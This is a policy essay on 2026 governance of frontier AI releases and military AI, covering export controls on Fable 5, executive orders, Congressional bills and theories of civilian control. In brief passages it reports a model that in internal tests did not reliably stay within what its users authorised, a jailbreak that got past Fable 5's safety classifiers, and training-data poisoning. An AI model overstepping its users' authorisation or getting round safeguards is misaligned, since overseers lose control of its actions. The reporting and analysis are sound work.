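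If Anthropic gave a German engineer in San Francisco a copy of Fable 5's weights, that would probably be a "deemed export", because US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A customer in Munich who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, which stay on a server in America. The Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

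The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled programmer can reconstruct the source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude the finished program.

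Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which the dangerous answers are controlled technology because they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

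He nevertheless found the legal framework at least plausible, unlike the supply chain designation. No statute authorized Truman to seize the steel mills, whereas Lutnick had one that clearly gives him power over exports, though his claim that this was an export is doubtful. No court has ruled on it. Anthropic negotiated, while another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

### How the suspension ended

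The two sides settled the matter through private letters. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He exempted a list of American organisations, as well as their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls after his department had assessed the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). He kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic did not honour its commitments.

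Anthropic has published what it agreed to do, but not which parts the government insisted on. It trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to an older model, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. As a safety margin, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and it maintains that the Amazon jailbreak never got beyond that margin.

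The company also made four broader commitments. It will give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It will tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and it will work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this formalises what Anthropic was already doing. Before the launch, US officials, the British government's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, but the testing did not prevent the order.

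Neither side has published a standard for deciding the next case. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low on the first criterion. The scheme is sensible, but the companies writing it make the products it would be used to judge.

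Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if disclosing them can get a product recalled. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone reports a flaw. Both criticisms concern arbitrary use of the power more than the power itself, which Anthropic did not oppose. In a policy essay published two days before the letter, Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and argued that the government should be able to block any model that proved unacceptably dangerous in that testing. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic accepted much more state authority over the release of its models than it had over their use, and the dispute over release was about evidence and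 procedure.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, Donald Trump had chosen a voluntary system. His order of 2 June (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners.

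The order does not require developers to take part and sets no penalty. It says that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An early draft would have made review mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May, all five leading American laboratories had already agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

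The disclaimer means that the order creates no licensing power, but it does not stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer bypasses the order's process.

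That makes it hard to call the system voluntary. Within weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, but cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick then posted that his team had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The word "approve" implies a licensing authority, which the president had disclaimed that same month.

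The 2 June order creates no rights that a company can enforce, whereas a formal licensing system would at least have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that officials had completed the framework's details, but officials had still not released them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers, but that does not explain why the procedure should be secret too. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. An article in War on the Rocks argued for a permanent institution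 that would apply one process to every developer and would trust Anthropic's word about its own safeguards no more than a competitor's.

### The accord of 29 September and Clayton's appointment

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee responsible for making sure problems get fixed.

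These promises are useful, particularly the outside audit, because most developers have been the main judges of their own safety work. But the accord has no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also sets no penalty and gives no outsider the right to delay a release. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

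On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton may have influence, since the NSA is among the agencies he coordinates. But a president cannot create a power to license or recall commercial products by appointing someone. To block a release, Clayton would need another official to use an existing power, such as export control, or Congress to pass a new statute.

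Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to Lieu's office, the bill would require frontier developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. Anthropic already had that ability in June.

### Models that companies held back themselves

Developers made most of the strictest release decisions of 2026. In April, although no law required it, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, from the general public because of the model's hacking abilities. It gave selected companies access first so that they could repair their systems.

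OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. At the end of September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

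Whether the company or the government decided to refuse a customer access matters when someone wants to challenge the decision. OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it can change the threshold. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was costly and looks responsible, and it reflects knowledge that no agency is likely to have at such an early stage. A less careful company with the same test results could have released the model, and no federal official would have had a clear power to stop it.

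### Enforceable law in Europe and the states

The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a release. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and, under Article 93, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

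The Commission can keep a model off the European market under a published law that applies to every developer, roughly the kind of law Amodei asked Washington for. But it cannot make a company or a foreign government supply a model. European customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a letter from an American official, and no European institution had a say in the decision.

The Act also leaves out the subject of the Pentagon dispute, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army built a language model into a targeting system, the Act would not cover that system, although the company that made the model would still have its ordinary duties for the version it sold to the public.

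American states have acted sooner than Congress, but their laws focus on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but it can hold a company to its own published rules. A developer that promised to withhold a dangerous model and then released it could face a penalty. The company may loosen that promise before releasing the model if it publishes the change and its reasons.

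New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Illinois also has a frontier AI statute.

| Instrument | Who decides on a release | Can it stop a release? | Sanction |
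|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | The commerce secretary | Yes, for foreign nationals, and in June for everyone in practice | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer, after optional government testing | No | None |
| White House accord | The developer and its board | No | None |
| Company safety framework | The developer | Yes, for its own models | None, unless a state enforces the framework |
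| EU AI Act | The developer, subject to the Commission | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California statute | The developer | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York statute, from 2027 | The developer | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Public ownership

A government that owned a model would decide itself whether to release it, and would not need to regulate the release. The United States government does not currently own the leading models, but the Department of Energy's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, the department is combining those machines with federal scientific data to train models for research. Its partners include private developers such as OpenAI and Google. The government has also requested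 $46 billion for AI infrastructure that it would own.

Owning computers would make the government less dependent on a few cloud companies. It could run a model that the supplier could not switch off, much as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. But it would still have to license a model or train its own, and licensing one would bring back the argument over terms.

The government could also seek influence over releases by buying shares in AI developers. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the investment gives taxpayers a share of any gains but very little control. A similar stake in an AI developer would not let officials decide whether a model is released unless it came with special rights like those of the OpenAI Foundation.

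The most ambitious proposal is a single national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AI as capable as humans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a technology with decisive military power should be under a public chain of command and its checks, because the alternative is to trust the head of a private company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money or call officials to testify. Nobody outside OpenAI had such powers over the company when it weighed the release of Astra.

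In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the main argument against merging the leading developers into one project. A merger would remove the competition that now limits each developer, and whoever ran the combined project could gain enormous power over everyone else, including the institutions meant to supervise it. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising development would be a mistake.

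The events of 2026 support their side more than Aschenbrenner's. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Anthropic could publish its test results, and outsiders could compare the model with its competitors. When Hegseth blacklisted the company, it could sue, with support in court from its rivals' employees. Under a single government project, the same officials would control the model, its release, its military use and most of the evidence about its risks. Congress could put independent civilians in charge, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but even that law let the president make the final decision when the military objected.

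## 2026: what Congress did and what the public said it wanted

The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, but by late November 2026 Congress had enacted none of the limits on military AI that its members had proposed that year. The proposals that got furthest were in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill. They would turn much of the Pentagon's existing policy into law but would not ban autonomous weapons.

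### A private letter and a failed amendment

Senior senators first tried persuasion. In the last week of February, before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out, four of them wrote privately to the company and the Pentagon, urging the two sides to settle and asking the Pentagon for more time, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Roger Wicker and Jack Reed lead the Armed Services Committee for the Republicans and the Democrats, and Mitch McConnell and Chris Coons lead the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. The Pentagon depends on these four for its budget, but their letter did not put any of that money at risk, and the Pentagon did not extend the deadline.

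On 5 March a group of leaders from defence, business and technology wrote to the heads of both armed services committees. They argued that section 3252 exists to keep out foreign adversaries and that using it against an American company set a dangerous precedent (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, 2026). By that evening the Pentagon had formally notified Congress that it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

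Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment when the House Financial Services Committee was revising the Defense Production Act. It would have barred agencies from blacklisting a firm for refusing to deploy its technology where that could harm US citizens. His office said the aim was to stop agencies "retaliating against vendors and developers of high-risk technologies" in *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026). The committee rejected the amendment by 25 votes to 16 on 4 March, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

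In the steel seizure case, the justices gave weight to a proposal that Congress had voted down. The government could try a similar argument here, but only one committee of one chamber rejected this proposal, and some members may have disliked the drafting more than the idea.

### Four Senate bills

Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that they had "really no law" on AI to follow. "That's on us," she said, meaning both parties. In March she introduced the AI Guardrails Act. The Pentagon said it already complied with the limits she wanted, according to a report reposted by Newswav. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in late February, during the stand-off with Anthropic, that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the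 bill would change little for the Pentagon. But Parnell was relying on the Pentagon's own definition of mass surveillance, which excludes the data it buys.

Three more Democrats introduced bills in early June. Kirsten Gillibrand's is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly's is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff's is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. All three bills went to the Armed Services Committee.

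| Sponsor and date | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March | No killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | No AI monitoring of people in the United States without a legal basis | AI may not launch or detonate them |
| Gillibrand, 2 June | Banned, except non-lethal systems and supervised systems for local defence | No AI tracking or analysis of US persons in the country, with exceptions for cybersecurity and force protection | AI may not select targets or carry out a launch |
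| Kelly, 4 June | The Pentagon's testing director must certify unsupervised weapons before use | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Schiff, 8 June | Senior review, and a named commander accountable for each engagement | No AI location tracking without a warrant or similar legal authority; no buying of personal data | AI may not replace the human in the decision |

Gillibrand's rule on weapons is the closest to Anthropic's. Her bill would ban a drone that hunts vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours, even with an operator watching, because the drone is attacking rather than defending a fixed place. Kelly would allow the same drone after certification. His design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design", so the Pentagon could argue that a very fast weapon is exempt from the requirement for human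 intervention. Slotkin's wording comes largely from Directive 3000.09 and leaves the same room for argument over what is "appropriate". González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI.

Gillibrand's bill also addresses the danger that Emil Michael saw in Anthropic. It treats the "poisoning" of training data or of a model's update system as a security incident. Suppliers would have to report such incidents within 72 hours or seven days, depending on the kind, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The Pentagon would learn more from a hacked supplier and could deal with the problem without blacklisting anyone, although a developer bent on sabotage would not report itself.

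### The defence authorisation bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy each year, and because Congress nearly always passes it, members attach other proposals to it. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft's AI provisions came mostly from a bill that Reed and Coons had introduced two days earlier, and also included large parts of Kelly's bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions. Slotkin had told NOTUS that she expected the draft to include her text too (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

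A Senate Armed Services Committee draft would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, according to the committee's summary. The draft keeps the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon and must have a fail-safe that restores manual control, and the weapon must record how it selected its targets. The draft bans using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

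Moving the review into statute would protect it from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only requirements not set by statute. But *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the draft does not address the directive's own waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive. The draft also gives more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two thirds.

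The draft would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang finds it less specific than the other Democratic proposals, and a less specific ban leaves more for the Pentagon's lawyers to interpret.

The House bill takes a lighter approach. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and requires procedures to identify the commanders who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Trump had already ordered a rewrite of that policy, Directive 3000.09, in his June memorandum on AI in national security, with a 90-day deadline that fell on 3 September. The House bill would therefore require a second revision, with more instructions about its contents.

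The House committee went further than the existing directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the committee's members wanted to extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, because AI might generate lists of targets. This would help cover programs that only recommend targets, a gap that the strike on the school in Minab exposed.

On 14 July, the Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed to begin debate on its bill, voting 50 to 46. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise text. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final version by 3 January 2027.

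### How two proposals would have changed the Anthropic dispute

If Liccardo's amendment had been law on 27 February, the Pentagon could presumably still have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from OpenAI, but it would have had much more trouble defending the supply chain designations.

The D.C. Circuit judges thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its terms, which weakened the company's retaliation claim. That view would have helped Anthropic under Liccardo's amendment, which protected the refusal itself. The government would probably have answered that it acted out of distrust. It could also have pointed to the amendment's condition about harm to US citizens, which clearly covers a refusal to help watch Americans but may not cover a refusal to let Claude choose targets in Iran.

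Schiff's bill would have narrowed what "all lawful uses" meant. It would have barred the Pentagon from buying personal data about US persons from brokers, or getting it from another agency that had bought it. It would also have barred the Pentagon from using AI to track the location of anyone in the United States without a warrant or similar legal authority. The bill expressly covers intelligence analysis, which OpenAI's amended contract leaves for a separate agreement. Much of the bulk data analysis that reportedly caused the February talks to fail would have been illegal regardless of the contract's terms.

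The bill also bans AI uses with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of such tracking. An analyst who looks for a foreign courier and ends up following Americans would break this rule, while OpenAI's clause covers only "deliberate" tracking. The Pentagon could reasonably object that its analysts often can't tell in advance whose phone they are following. The dispute over weapons would have continued, because Schiff would allow fully autonomous weapons that pass review.

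### Money, reports and hearings

Congress can also forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a particular use of AI. It regularly attaches spending restrictions to funding laws. For example, the stopgap law that funds the Pentagon until 11 December generally bars it from starting new programmes. That delays some AI projects, whether or not they are dangerous.

A more precise condition would normally go into the full-year funding bill, which Congress has not passed. A House committee approved a $1.072 trillion bill in June, but the full House has not voted on it and Senate appropriators have not produced their own. A 2025 law also gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion outside the annual process, and the Pentagon had committed 97.5 per cent of that by the end of September 2026. Even a clear spending ban would be hard to enforce when the military gets a model inside another company's product, as it did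 with Claude in Maven.

Congress has had more success in requiring reports. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, and explain in unclassified form the reason, the weapon and how long it expects the waiver to last. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to report again if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

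The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, and systems used only for research or testing are exempt. A powerful model used by only a few dozen targeting officers might never get this assessment.

Individual members of Congress can ask questions but have little power to compel answers. In March Gillibrand asked AI companies what rules governed the Pentagon's access to their models and what the companies could do about misuse. She also called for a bipartisan investigation into the Minab strike, including whether AI had helped select the target. A committee normally needs the support of its chair or its majority to issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and in 2026 her party was in the minority in both chambers.

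### The president's order to contractors

Trump signed Executive Order 14438 on 20 November, less than three weeks after his party lost both chambers. It covers every federal contractor and subcontractor. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) says a contractor must immediately notify the White House and its agency of any "pending or future congressional request" about its work with the executive branch. It must also withhold any communications that the White House or the agency decides are covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to confidentiality. Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of firms that disobey or barring those firms from future work.

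If a House committee asked OpenAI in February 2027 how often its classifiers had blocked a request from the Pentagon, OpenAI would have to notify the White House even if the answer contained nothing privileged. If the White House then claimed privilege over OpenAI's emails with the Pentagon, the company could face contempt proceedings for withholding them or lose its government business for handing them over. This matters for military AI because most of the contracts are unpublished, and few outside the government other than the suppliers know what they contain.

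The order has a legitimate purpose. Officials share sensitive plans with contractors, and claiming privilege does little once a contractor has given the document away. A duty to notify would be enough to address that problem. The duty to obey instructions goes further, because it lets the executive decide how much Congress may learn about the executive.

Trump also asserts that Congress needs a valid legislative purpose that does not intrude on "core Executive functions". A committee drafting rules for military AI clearly has a legislative purpose, but the White House could still argue that questions about particular operations intrude on those functions.

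Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information* (2026), relies on two Supreme Court cases. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Court recognised Congress's power to investigate waste and corruption in government departments, and in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) it gave independent contractors some protection for their speech.

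No court has ruled on the order. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that the order does not enforce itself. Agencies have to impose the duties on their contractors, and Trump set no deadline for the guidance on how to do so. Many companies may comply anyway, because suing could cost them more than staying silent.

### What the midterms may change

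Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over on 3 January 2027. By 12 November they had at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats. Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, and Reed its Senate counterpart. Smith has promised to seek more public testimony from senior officials, revive an investigations subcommittee, and scrutinize contracts awarded to private companies. The committees could use subpoenas to pursue questions like Gillibrand's, though the new order would make those questions harder to answer.

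New laws will be harder to pass. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the count of 12 November, Democrats would need 35 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override Trump. That might be possible for a defence bill, since Republicans on the Senate committee have already accepted limits on military AI and Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill for fiscal year 2021. But McConnell is retiring and Coons may move to the Foreign Relations Committee, so the defence spending subcommittee may lose both senators who wrote its February letter.

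Reed and Smith must also decide whether to settle for a compromise on the current bill in December, while Republicans still control both chambers, or let it expire and write a new one as chairs. Waiting might produce stronger limits, but it would leave Hegseth in control of the directive for longer.

### What polls can show

The election is weak evidence of what voters want from military AI, because they were choosing candidates on many issues at once. Pollsters can ask about a single issue, but the results depend heavily on the question.

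Between November 2020 and January 2021, Ipsos polled about 19,000 people in 28 countries on the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one per cent were opposed, as were a majority of the Americans polled. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against such weapons, commissioned the poll. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, reported a less clear-cut result. In his survey experiment, Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when they heard either of two arguments the Pentagon would make, that other countries were developing the weapons or that they would protect American troops. The Ipsos poll gave respondents no reason to want the weapons.

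Both surveys predate the Anthropic dispute, and their questions were about the weapons rather than who should set the limits. Someone can dislike a weapon and still think the Pentagon should decide whether to use it. Questions about who decides are also easy to slant. "Should a private company be able to overrule the military?" and "Should the government be able to punish a company for refusing to help spy on Americans?" both encourage people to answer no. A person could consistently answer no to both, and each side could then claim that person's support.

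A poll can show whether people accept a decision-maker's authority, but not whether they have good reason to. Majority support would not make warrantless surveillance constitutional, and Dario Amodei would not become a public official even if most people trusted Anthropic. Polls are more useful for testing claims to speak for the public. Hegseth wrote that the American people would decide the fate of their armed forces. If most Americans opposed a use of AI, he might still have the legal authority to order it, but he could not truthfully say he was carrying out their wishes.

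## How well each claim to authority stands up

Polls can show whether people accept a decision-maker, but a claim to legitimate authority needs reasons that should persuade even those who dislike the decision. Democratic theorists look for those reasons in how someone gained power, and think a fair election gives the winner a claim to authority even over those who voted for the loser. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asked instead whether people do better by deferring. A ship's captain, for example, should follow an unelected harbour pilot because the pilot knows where the rocks are. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rests on the government's election, while Anthropic's warning about unreliable weapons is closer to the pilot's claim, which rests on knowledge.

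### Officials answer to voters

Donald Trump, Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael all argued that the government should decide how the armed forces use AI. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. How a country defends itself is a public matter, and the decision binds everyone in the country.
2. In a democracy, people who answer to voters should make decisions of that kind.
3. The president and his officials answer to voters, and the heads of AI companies do not.
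4. So the president and his officials should decide how the armed forces use AI.

Few people in the dispute reject this argument outright, and Dario Amodei and OpenAI have conceded most of it. In Fox News' *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military*, a Pentagon veteran wrote that no private corporation should hold "an effective veto" over national defence. But the writer also called both sides' concerns legitimate and wanted to keep a human in the kill chain. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still favour limits like Anthropic's, provided the government imposes them.

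The argument's conclusion does not follow from its third step, because members of Congress answer to voters too. The argument supports leaving decisions to elected people, but not to the executive alone. When Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which no statute allowed, the argument from election counted against him. His defenders can reply that Congress could have limited military AI at any time and has not, which leaves the choice to the commander in chief. That reply is good when applied to military operations but poor when applied to punishing a supplier, because Congress has legislated on when the Pentagon may exclude one.

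Voters can also hold officials accountable only for what voters can learn about. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, an opinion article hostile to military AI, says the major contracts of 2025 and 2026 remain national security secrets, so outsiders have to infer what they can from vague disclosures. This is broadly right, although OpenAI has published the main clauses of its contract. The usual answer is that members of Congress with access to secrets can check on voters' behalf, but that answer has been weaker since Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress. Oversight does less to justify an official's authority when the official controls what the overseers may learn.

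These objections weaken the executive's claim without handing its authority to Anthropic, whose executives answer to voters even less.

A different objection is that lawful uses may still be wrong. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that legal compliance is not enough, because the Western alliance has drawn its strength for eighty years from moral legitimacy and shared values. On this view, a lawful strike could still do the country lasting damage. The Pentagon's supporters would ask who should make that judgment, since every government makes unwise decisions and voters can remove it for them.

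### What civilian control asks of a supplier

Scholars of civil-military relations have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. They ask how elected officials can govern specialists who know more than they do and could do great harm.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington criticised "subjective control", in which one civilian group keeps the army obedient by filling it with people who share its politics. He preferred "objective control", in which civilians let officers run their own professional affairs, and in return the officers stay out of politics and serve whichever government holds legitimate authority.

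If officials treated an AI supplier in this way, they would defer to it on technical matters, such as whether a model can reliably tell a tank from a tractor, and would make policy themselves. Anthropic's argument about weapons fits that division well, but its argument about surveillance does not. Trump's complaint that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" fits subjective control, because a supplier's politics would be the reason for dropping it. If each new administration chose suppliers that way, the armed forces would have to change their software after elections. The comparison between companies and officers is limited, however, because Huntington's officers accept political neutrality and military discipline in exchange for their autonomy, while AI companies lobby, criticise ministers and presidents, and can leave the business.

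In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver describes the same relationship in the terms economists use for employers and employees. Civilians are the principals, who want a job done. Soldiers are their agents, who know more about the job and may have their own ideas about how to do it. Feaver says agents "shirk" when they do something other than what the principals want, even if they work hard at it and act from conviction. Civilians discourage this by monitoring soldiers and punishing disobedience. He also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong. A general may warn a president that a policy will fail, but he has to carry it out if it is lawful, because judging presidents is up to voters.

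A company would be shirking, in Feaver's sense, if it accepted the Pentagon's terms and secretly trained its model to perform badly. Rejecting a term before signing is not shirking, because the company has not yet agreed to be anyone's agent. The right to be wrong lets civilians make a bad decision and obliges only their subordinates to help.

AI complicates this picture because the model acts as another agent that both the Pentagon and the developer try to direct. Theo Lipsky, an Army officer who teaches social sciences at West Point, made this argument in War on the Rocks in November 2026. Lebanon24's Arabic account of it, *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟* ("Who owns the decision to go to war when companies' algorithms enter armies?"), describes two alignment problems. The state has to keep its army in line with the constitution, and somebody has to keep the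 army's AI in line with human aims and values. Lipsky thinks armies and AI systems are hard to control for similar reasons. Both can do great damage and need some independence to be useful, outsiders struggle to see how they work, and their overseers judge them largely by how they perform in training.

Lipsky compares the US Constitution with the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. According to Lebanon24, he finds that Anthropic's document contains many values and principles but lacks strict rules about who may decide what. This gap is serious in a military setting, where even a model with excellent values needs rules for whose orders to follow when a commander, a cabinet secretary and a court disagree.

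Lipsky suggests two remedies to the Pentagon. It could give military models operating instructions that reflect the Constitution, the law and military policy. A more ambitious option is for its experts to write a behavioural framework with the developers, who would use it in training. A joint framework would let companies help shape military AI openly rather than dispute it afterwards. But the Pentagon and its suppliers would then be writing their own rules, and Lipsky accepts that civilian officials might misuse military AI too. He therefore suggests that a select committee of Congress or a joint commission of government bodies set limits and oversee development, with a fixed term to keep it from acquiring permanent interests. His model is the civilian commission of 1946, but that commission owned the uranium and the plants, whereas a new one would have to regulate products it did not own.

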